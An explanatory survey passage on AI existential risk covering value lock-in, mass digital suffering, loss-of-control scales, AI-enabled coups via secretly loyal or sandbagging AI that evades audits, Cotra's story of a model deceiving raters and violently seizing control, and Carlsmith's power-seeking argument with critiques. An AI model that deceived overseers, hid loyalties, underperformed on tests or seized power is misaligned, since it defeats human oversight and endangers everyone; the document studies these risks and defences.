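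Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can answer that past regimes fell for known reasons, including the deaths of rulers, disloyal armies, popular revolt and foreign conquest, and that AI could remove each of these. The historical record would then be a poor guide to how long a regime with advanced AI would last. This is a good answer to the claim that lock-in is impossible, but a less persuasive reason to expect lock-in, because a regime would need to remove every serious cause of failure, including some that history hasn't revealed yet. One might be a flaw shared by all copies of its AI systems. A lifespan of a thousand years seems much easier to defend than one of a million, and a thousand years might not be long enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

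Values could also become fixed without a dictator. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, which would have had worse moral defects than today's systems without troubling many people at the time. Sahoo worries that governments in 2050 might be run by systems that still follow the values of 2026. In the mildest version, people could retrain the systems at any time. The values become locked in only if people lose that ability, or if the systems have shaped opinion so thoroughly that nobody wants to retrain them.

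### Suffering on a vast scale

Researchers call the danger of vast suffering an s-risk, short for suffering risk. By the usual definition, the suffering must greatly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. That total is already large, since people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. A civilization would probably have to spread into space or run enormous numbers of conscious computer programs to cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

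In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Tobias Baumann distinguishes suffering that arises as a side effect from suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. An AI system might create trillions of digital workers because they were useful, regardless of whether they were in pain. Deliberate harm could come from a cruel ruler, or from a conflict in which one side threatened to torture simulated people unless the other gave in, and then carried out the threat.

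Even a small chance that such programs are conscious could matter a great deal. Suppose ten billion people live happily while ten trillion digital workers serve them, and there is a 1% chance that all the workers suffer. The expected number of suffering workers is 100 billion, ten times the number of happy people. Many philosophers distrust this way of reasoning because it lets small probabilities of enormous harm outweigh almost anything people are sure about.

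Vast suffering need not be permanent, as Greaves's example of the sadist shows. It is more likely to last if the people or systems in charge benefit from it and the victims can't resist. Slavery existed for thousands of years and ended in many countries partly because enslaved people revolted, escaped and told others what had happened to them. But the owner of a digital worker could edit out its ability to complain. In practice, permanent suffering would probably require some kind of lock-in.

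It could happen without disempowerment, since the ten billion people in the example could be free, prosperous and fully in charge. Their world would seem fine to someone who counts only human welfare, but someone who also counts the workers' welfare might think extinction would have been better.

### Which losses of control are existential

Policymakers usually discuss these dangers as "loss of control", a term that covers everything from a shopping program that doesn't follow instructions to the end of humanity. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, tried to put such events on one scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

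They wanted to rank each scenario by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Because they had no separate measure of persistence, they used the same dollar estimate for both. A score of 0 stands for $1 of damage and a score of 100 for $550 trillion, with the steps between them on a logarithmic scale. For damage of *D* dollars,

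$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5\times 10^{14})}$$

Stix and colleagues divide the scale into three levels. A "deviation" is easy to contain and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a score of 62. They took this limit from a US government assessment of national-level threats and adjusted it for inflation. One example of a deviation is a coding system that wiped a company's database after someone told it to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control does great harm that people can eventually contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are at this level, including two pandemics and a large war. The other four end in human extinction and count as "strict" loss of control, the only existential level, where the harm is permanent and as severe as possible.

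The scale works best for dramatic disasters. Because both scores come from one estimate, it can't distinguish a terrible but brief event from a milder one that never ends. Persistence here is about stopping a harm while it unfolds rather than repairing the damage afterward, which Stix and colleagues compare to stopping a row of dominoes as they fall instead of standing them up again. A pandemic could end within a year and still leave too few people to rebuild. The top of the scale, $550 trillion, is also oddly low for the loss of humanity's whole future, since it equals only about five and a half years of the world's economic output at its 2022 level.

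Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. A dollar measure would probably not capture it anyway, since the economy might be booming at the time. Applying their levels to the outcomes in this section gives the following results.

| Event | Level on the scale | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding system wipes a company's database | Deviation | No |
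| AI locks administrators out of hospitals and ports until people take the systems offline | Bounded | No |
| Collapse from which survivors never rebuild | Strict, if the level covers more than extinction | Yes |
| Permanent, peaceful loss of human influence | Not covered | Yes, if much better futures were possible |
| Permanent dictatorship with obedient AI systems | Not covered, because the ruler still controls the AI | Yes, if much better futures were possible |
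| Permanent suffering of digital workers who serve free people | Not covered, for the same reason | Depends on whether the workers are conscious and count morally |

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think the problem starts earlier, because most writers on the subject never define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausible goals whose outcome isn't already certain, and to achieve them reliably. On this view, controlling the AI is only one possible way for people to get what they care about, and it may not be enough.

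In Chin and colleagues' account, control has four requirements, and the repair of the ozone layer shows how humanity can meet them. Governments set a goal in 1987 when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone, and later reset it by tightening the limits. The control loop worked, because scientists measured the damage, governments decided what to do and companies changed their products. Chemists could develop substitutes, which gave governments enough means to deal with obstacles, a requirement that Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. And the goals of the countries and companies were close enough for them to cooperate.

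AI could undermine any of the four without gaining control of anything itself. For example, faked evidence could spoil the measurements, or automated trading could move faster than regulators can react. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and that such losses have long occurred. Their definition therefore covers many ordinary setbacks. A loss is existential only if it also affects humanity as a whole, concerns its most important goals and can't be reversed.

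Nobody has ever controlled history as a whole, but control comes in degrees, and people have sometimes acted together to change their future, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Humanity therefore has some control to lose, although some writers object that it has never been in control of its future.

The definition is most useful for the comfortable world in which AI systems look after everyone. People there reliably get the food, health and entertainment they want, but this doesn't show that they are in control, because they would get these things whatever they decided. If they set a goal that the AI systems didn't already share, such as running their own courts again, they would fail.

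## Coups by people who control advanced AI

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. The plotters want AI systems that obey them, so the coup doesn't require the systems to rebel or malfunction. Plotters have historically depended on soldiers to take power and on many other people to keep the country running afterwards. Advanced AI could reduce or end that dependence.

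### What counts as a coup

For *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) merged 14 earlier lists of coups, checked the events against news archives and kept only those that fit one definition. They define a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition doesn't require any deaths, and most attempts are bloodless.

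Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, including 169 in Africa and 12 in Europe. Of the 457, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Attempts became less common after the mid-1960s but have continued, and Powell and Thyne have provisionally added one in Niger on August 29, 2026. Their dataset records 245 coup-related removals of leaders by 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Totals vary with the definition used. In *Seizing Power*, another political scientist, Naunihal Singh, counts 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 alone.

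Powell and Thyne's definition separates coups from revolutions, which crowds carry out, and from civil wars, in which rebels fight the government from outside. It also excludes self-coups, in which leaders seize extra power for themselves.

| Event | Coup attempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet officials depose Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 | Yes, a failed one | They held power for less than seven days |
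| Iranians overthrow Prime Minister Mosaddeq in 1953 with help from the CIA | Yes | Foreigners only played a supporting role |
| Tanzania's army drives out the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979 | No | A foreign army was the main actor |
| Protests lead to the South Korean president's resignation in 1960 | No | Nobody in the government tried to take power |
| An elected president uses loyal drones to dissolve parliament | No | The president is already the chief executive |
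| The head of an AI company takes over the government | No | The company is outside the state |

Researchers who study AI use "coup" in a broader sense that includes the cases in the last two rows, which are among those that worry them most. The 49.7% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI-enabled coup would succeed.

An elected leader can also gradually remove the checks on their power by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists and changing the law. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson, a researcher, gives Venezuela as the best example. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but it is hard to say exactly when it changed. Davidson calls the end point of such a process an executive coup.

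### Why soldiers back a coup

Singh studied seven coup attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union in detail, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that soldiers mostly back the side they expect to win, because few want to fight their own comrades and even fewer want to be on the losing side. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what they think the others will do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he rejects two rival views, in which a coup is like a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins.

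Suppose an officer values ending up on the winning side at 10 and on the losing side at −10, and adds 4 for supporting the government, which they prefer. If they think the coup will win with probability *p*, joining is worth 20*p* − 10 and opposing is worth 14 − 20*p*. They do better by joining when *p* is above 60%, even though they would rather the coup failed. Each officer who changes sides makes the coup look more likely to win, which persuades others to follow.

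A small minority can therefore succeed if the majority don't realize that they are a majority. A coup can also fail when the plotters have more force. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the Soviet plotters of 1991 had much more force than their opponent Boris Yeltsin, but his side persuaded people that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

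Orbach, who has written histories of coup plots in Germany and Japan, finds the theory useful but thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country. In Japan in 1936, officers were considering joining a revolt when the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The Japanese and Turkish cases still fit a looser version of Singh's theory, because the emperor and the crowds also changed what soldiers expected to happen.

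A coup plotter whose machines simply follow orders would have less need to convince people that the coup will succeed, because the machines would act without waiting to see which side is winning.

### Replacing the people a plotter needs

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case for this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and that can control both robots and computers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the premise that rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI could end this dependence.

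Plotters could benefit well before an army is fully automated. Let *n* be the share of the force that a plotter needs, and *a* the share that consists of machines loyal to the plotter. As long as *a* is smaller than *n*, the share of the remaining humans who must join is

$$\frac{n-a}{1-a}$$

If a coup needs 60% of the force and half of the force is automated, the machines supply 50 percentage points and people supply the other 10. The coup then needs only 20% of the human soldiers, compared with 60% in an army without machines.

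| Loyal machines, as a share of the force | Humans who must join, if the coup needs 60% of the force |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% or more | none |

The 60% is only an illustration, and Singh's work suggests the real figure can be much lower. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that 10% of the AI systems could be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

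Leaders might get robots loyal to them simply by asking. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. Its head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, so in some situations they would carry out an illegal order. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its wording would forbid an army of robots loyal to the president.

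Someone who couldn't openly prepare a coup might give AI systems a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might design weapons that an army then buys. The army might not inspect those weapons until several generations after the original tampering.

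Exclusive access to the best AI would help someone plot a coup even if no army used that AI. Leaders of an AI project might have millions of AI systems with expert-level skills working for them while their opponents had much weaker ones. They could also conceal this advantage, because a system secretly loyal to them could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

These advantages can build on one another. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional story in which Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project in 2030. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and, on the advice of one of them, makes all later systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organization has AI good enough to detect this. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks built with these systems. When the president moves toward war, Reeves has robots surround the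 White House and declares himself head of state.

### Three routes to power

Reeves takes over an army that already exists. Besides using a secret loyalty or a badly designed chain of command, a plotter could hack the weapons, particularly if many of them shared the same weaknesses. The plotter wouldn't need to control every weapon, since disabling some would keep other units from intervening. Human soldiers could be misled as well. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell the officers that the coup has broad support. These officers would all be consulting one source, unlike people in Turkey, who had many sources of news.

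Someone without access to an army might build a private force. Building one normally takes years and thousands of workers, so people would notice it long before it could challenge a national army. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company's AI systems automate their own development and then most other work. The company earns trillions of dollars and builds factories staffed by general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones and uses the drones against military and government leaders. This route requires the most advanced AI and an enormous industrial base, but it doesn't require any soldiers to change sides.

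The slowest route starts with an elected government, which could use AI to watch its citizens, prosecute opponents selectively and flood the country with propaganda. It could also use AI to replace civil servants who might leak information or refuse orders. Even officials who sympathize with a leader can hesitate to do something cruel or illegal themselves. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, there may be nobody left who can prevent it.

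Some of the necessary tools are already in use. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including license-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They looked for features that help governments avoid accountability or repress people, such as police access to data collected for other purposes, weak rules against misuse, and human review that is only a formality. They found such features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations.

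The study covers only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information that had enough public documentation, so it can't show how common these features are. Nor does it show that any of the democracies is heading for a coup. But it suggests that a leader who wanted to dismantle democratic checks would already have some of the tools.

### Whether AI would replace soldiers and officials

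If people have to launch the weapons or sign the arrest warrants, they can refuse, so the risk of a coup depends heavily on how far automation goes. Forethought expects armies to be cautious but thinks competition between countries will push them to automate, especially during a war or the threat of one. People might dismiss warnings about coups as speculation when an enemy seems close to gaining an advantage.

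Davidson thinks part of this scenario might turn out to be too hard. He told AXRP that armies will probably have hundreds of different AI systems running different kinds of equipment, rather than simply replacing each soldier with a robot. A company's general-purpose model would have to help design all these systems so that one person could later control them. Military contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign sabotage.

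Companies that supply weapons already have some power over armies, yet Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because soldiers committed to the law operate the weapons, and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need those soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company would not need to conspire with others. An army that automated only its transport and repair work would still have soldiers who could refuse to take part in a coup.

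Keeping a ruler in power would also take more automation than putting one there. A few loyal units may be enough to occupy a capital, but somebody then has to run the hospitals, ports and tax offices. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because it had become so unpopular and the country was doing so badly. A ruler with a robot army but an economy that still relied on human workers could face the same problem.

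### Whether a loyalty could stay hidden

Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models. Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty and found, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, that outside audits mostly missed it, while a check of the training data caught it. Whether a loyalty stays hidden may therefore depend on how much access a company gives its inspectors, and a chief executive who had planted one would have a strong reason to limit that access.

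Kwon and colleagues also report that a widely available model routinely consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can favor someone without telling its users. But the paper defines a secret loyalty as intentional, and the behavior alone doesn't prove that anyone planned it. It was also visible enough for people to discover.

A secret loyalty that was useful in a coup might be harder to hide than the ones in experiments. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, the most worrying kinds operate in a wide range of situations or let the model choose how to help. Inspectors would have more chances to notice a loyalty that the model showed in many situations. One that appeared only in response to a single rare signal would be easier to hide, but of little use to a plotter who couldn't predict what the coup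 would require.

Inspectors would also have years to find a secret loyalty. Davidson points out that someone might develop a better test five years after a company trained its model and apply it to a stored copy. If there were a 10% chance of discovery each year, a secret loyalty would have a 59% chance of going undetected for five years and a 12% chance of going undetected for 20. An executive considering the plan might decide that it was too risky until AI was good enough to hide the evidence. A president could avoid this problem by demanding loyalty openly and claiming a legal right to it.

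Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that company leaders might also hesitate because, if they can make an AI system that hides its loyalty from everyone else, they should worry that it is hiding something from them. Davidson replied that the leaders might have private tests that they had never taught the system to pass, and that many people already expect companies to deploy systems despite some risk of misalignment. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread the system through the army faster than a cautious company would, so fear of misalignment could prevent some coups.

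### Whether rivals would have equal AI

If everyone has equally good AI, opponents of a coup can use theirs to find secret loyalties, fix security flaws and anticipate the plotters' moves. But Forethought gives several reasons to expect a few projects, or only one, to pull ahead. Training costs are rising, and a company whose AI can improve itself could leave its rivals behind. A government might also merge the leading projects for national security.

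Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. A six-month lead matters little at today's pace, but if AI made research ten times as fast, it would equal five years of today's progress. Access could also narrow inside the leading company, since most researchers would no longer need the best models once AI did their jobs.

There are also good reasons to share access to advanced AI. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking, but gave selected companies early access so they could repair important software. This gave defenders a head start and meant that more than one organization could use the model, although a private company decided who could use it to protect themselves.

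Having advanced AI of their own would help opponents much less against a head of state who already had a loyal robot army. Davidson thinks such a leader could succeed without exceptional strategic advice, because the plan is obvious once the robots obey. Opponents with equally capable AI still couldn't install it on the army's machines. Exclusive access to advanced AI therefore matters most for people who start outside the government. An elected leader could instead use ordinary political power to get loyal systems into the army and civil service.

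### Making a coup harder

Most proposed safeguards try to give machines or institutions the same ability to refuse that human soldiers and officials have now. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or bypass a company's security. Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The rule forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power.

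A model may not follow a written rule, and a plotter with access to the model could train it to ignore the rule. It can also be unclear during a coup who is acting legally. If a president and a supreme court each accuse the other of breaking the constitution, the machines need some way to decide whom to obey. Davidson's plotter, who controls 10% of the machines, hopes the other 90% will do nothing. Machines that actively resisted a coup would be a better deterrent, though people might not want robots to decide which government is legitimate.

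Forethought recommends spreading control among many people so that no official commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Major orders could require several officials to agree, and courts might be able to veto them. Armies should buy from several suppliers. If five suppliers each provide a fifth of the weapons, a plotter who corrupts one of them controls only 20%. But if all five use the same company's AI to design their weapons, that company could corrupt all the weapons, so the suppliers also need AI from different sources. Forethought also suggests off switches that don't depend on the AI and, more tentatively, a ban on fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens.

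Dividing control also has drawbacks. Sania and colleagues found that when many organizations share a system, each can blame the others for its misuse and oversight can fail. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a theoretical analysis, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) warn that AI agents could together defeat civilian control of computing infrastructure even if each agent's permissions look safe. Somebody therefore has to check the whole arrangement as well as its parts.

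Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to a model's training data, code and inner workings so that they can look for secret loyalties. Companies should divide development among separate teams and have several people review each change. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal any later tampering. The chief executive may be the most important person to guard against, so these protections have to work even when the chief executive orders someone to switch them off.

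Research on detecting secret loyalties is still at an early stage. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes proposals by Kwon and colleagues to build more test models with known loyalties and measure how well existing defenses catch them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) addresses attackers who plant a loyalty by corrupting a model's training data.

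Sharing AI more widely would make exclusive access less likely, but it could give dangerous tools to terrorists or hostile states. Forethought recommends sharing most strategic abilities widely and limiting the riskiest ones to several trusted groups, such as auditors and legislators from all the major parties. A single government project might protect dangerous models from thieves better than competing companies could, but it would create a single point of control, which is what allowed Reeves to take over.

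A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. Forethought replies that most potential plotters are probably opportunists, who might never try if success didn't look easy. Some protections are also hard for one person to undo, such as a contract that lets a supplier refuse certain uses of its AI. This reply is more convincing about company executives, who have governments above them, than about a popular president whose party controls the legislature. Even so, a president who had to cancel contracts and dismiss auditors would alert opponents while human soldiers could still act.

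### From a national coup to a permanent one

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for seven days, and many successful coups have had limited effects. After a coup in Mauritania in 2005, the leaders held elections and banned members of the military from running. An AI-enabled coup could also be temporary if the new ruler still needed human workers and other countries could support the opposition. It could be terrible for the people who lived through it without destroying humanity's long-term potential.

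To last, the regime would have to meet the demanding stability requirements of a lock-in. Forethought argues that a ruler could eventually replace every human supporter, including the closest allies, with AI. Strikes could still bring the ruler down until the economy was also automated.

For a coup to become a global catastrophe, its leaders would also have to extend their control from one country to the world. Forethought thinks this could happen after a coup in the country that leads in AI, if rapid progress gives that country overwhelming superiority. If it produced a quarter of the world's output, and AI then doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce 90% of the total after five years. Foreign governments might still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, unless the leading country found a way to disable those weapons. They could also keep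 up by building or buying similar AI, in which case the coup might remain a national disaster.

A coup in a smaller country would be much less likely to spread, though a foreign power with better AI might protect the new ruler from revolt. Davidson considers already autocratic countries, including China and Russia, at especially high risk because their leaders have fewer checks left to remove. China could one day lead in AI, and foreigners might not recognize a coup there because it might look like the existing government increasing its control.

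Even a ruler who defeated every human rival would depend on the AI systems being as loyal as they seemed. If the systems had only pretended to share the ruler's aims, they could later remove the ruler and keep control of the army.

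## Violent takeover by AI systems

AI systems that could betray a ruler could also seize power from everyone else. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems" in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra explains how it might happen with a story about a company called Magma and its model, Alex.

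Magma trains Alex on a huge variety of tasks. People rate the results, and the training reinforces whatever earns high ratings. Alex becomes good at making long plans and learns a lot about the world, including how its own training works and what its raters like. It is always careful to look safe, but it deceives the raters when a false impression will earn a better rating than the truth. The deception does limited damage as long as Magma can retrain Alex or shut it down.

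Then Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, and they change the world so quickly that people no longer understand most of what the copies do. Alex can then get more by seizing control than by pleasing people. If it wants high ratings, control would let it give itself the highest rating forever. If it wants something else, control would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that. Either way, it has a reason to fight off people who try to regain control, and perhaps to kill them.

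Magma might catch an early attempt and give Alex a very low rating for it. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient, since Alex could learn to wait until an attempt was likely to succeed.

She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce models that do advanced science on their own, and companies take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to work out what would happen without serious precautions, so her conclusion isn't a forecast.

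The comparison with a coup is useful but imperfect.

| | Traditional coup | AI-enabled coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seizes power | Officers or officials | People who command advanced AI | AI systems, against the will of humans |
| Whose support they need | Soldiers and officials | Fewer people, or eventually none | Other AI systems, and people until robots can replace them |
| Who rules afterwards | People | People | AI systems |

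Soldiers in a coup have to guess which side their comrades will join. Copies of Alex would find this easier, because they had the same training and would probably make the same choice. If the AI systems came from several companies, each would have to guess what the others would do, and a takeover could fail for the same reasons as a human coup.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to quantify this danger. Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

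His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the estimates gives his probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
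| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Whether a system's goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, it will do better with more money and computers, and worse if someone switches it off. If training leaves a system with unintended goals, it could therefore have a reason to seek power. Carlsmith still gives this premise only a 40% probability, partly because developers could train systems not to seek power and would find many of the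 remaining problems in tests.

A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to come first and companies to have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes, but he expects the least careful companies to take the risk and put pressure on the rest. Even after a disaster on that scale, people might contain the systems, recall products or ban some uses of AI, which is why he gives the fifth premise a probability of 40%.

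He describes all these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises.

### Would AI systems want that much power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Carlsmith and others need a much stronger claim than the one they defend. Power may help an AI system achieve many different goals, but it doesn't follow that the system will pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

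A catastrophic system would therefore have to care very little about what happens to people compared with its other goals. Misalignment alone isn't enough, since a system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

Thorstad accepts that training often produces unintended goals. For example, one agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut them down so fast elsewhere that it caused deforestation. But he points out that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that people ask to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumors so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

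The refusal is good evidence that modern models won't misunderstand such a request, but weak evidence about their goals, because Alex would have given the same answer while people were still in control. Thorstad makes a better argument when he says that no known case of a faulty goal comes close to the indifference to people that a catastrophe would require. He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, meant to show that most goals favor keeping one's options open, and concludes that it doesn't establish the stronger claim either.

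One can also question the last premise, because the loss might be much smaller if the AI systems that took over created a wonderful future. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent system to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this, since a machine that tries to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win if it got better at losing. He adds that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly instead of having it forced on them.

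### The trouble with multiplying

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low, and blames the method as well as the individual probabilities. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain will assign each step a probability near 50%. The final probability then depends mostly on the number of steps, since six steps at 50% give 1.6% and three give 12.5%.

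The steps are also connected. If misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, alignment has probably turned out to be hard and governments have probably been slow to act. Both would make complete disempowerment more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to take this into account, but it is hard to imagine being in a world where four alarming things have already happened.

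Soares himself assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the steps of a three-step version, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly filled in all six steps, he got 69%, so adding steps lowered even his estimate.

Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. That suggests the number of steps didn't determine his answer, although he already had the longer argument in mind. In his replies to Soares, he adds that some predictions do require many things to happen, and that multiplying is the right way to see why they are unlikely. An example is the tiny chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

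Soares recommends also listing everything that has to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if it has enough time to prepare (50% likely), the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy (75%) and the researchers are competent (60%). Its chance of survival is then 22.5%. These aren't his own estimates, but they show how someone with moderate views on every point can end up optimistic or pessimistic, depending on which list's probabilities they multiply.

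The two men also disagree about the fifth premise itself. Soares thinks few AI systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He also doubts that people would learn from such a disaster, since they did so little after COVID-19 to prevent the next pandemic. Carlsmith thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme reaction, perhaps including research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agrees that this might be enough but doesn't expect a disaster of that size.

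Reviewers who gave their own figures reached totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The reviewer with the lowest total put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%.

### Four ways to survive

Sceptics often attack a story about catastrophe for being too speculative without saying what they expect to happen instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive for the next few thousand years, and find four main ways:

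1. scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI (a "technical plateau");
2. humanity bans research that would lead to it (a "cultural plateau");
3. powerful AI systems exist but have no goal that would lead them to destroy humanity ("alignment");
4. some systems do have such a goal, but people reliably detect and disable them ("oversight").

Each protection matters only if the earlier ones fail. If *s₁* to *s₄* are the chances that each one works in that situation, the probability of destruction is

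$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people.

| Viewpoint | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
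| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each protection is a ninth as likely to work as the optimist does, and ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times higher. Someone who gave every protection between 5% and 25% would get a range from 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, apparently by mistake.)

Cappelen and colleagues think the danger is at least 5%, because each protection has serious problems. Huge numbers of AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous, so a technical plateau would have to begin early. A ban would require every major country to give up a profitable technology for thousands of years. Accidents might not lead to a ban, since cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal, although nuclear accidents did slow the building of reactors.

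Humanity could survive alongside an AI that ignored it, but that does not make alignment easy. If a company built an AI that flew off into space and left everyone alone, its engineers would go back to work on one they could use. Oversight has to keep working for a very long time. With a 0.1% risk of failure each year, it would have only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. For a 90% chance, the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

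If a ban is the best hope, preventing accidents could do harm. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that saves a small city from an AI in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops the research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety advocates should prepare to use any accident or near miss to argue for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let disasters happen.

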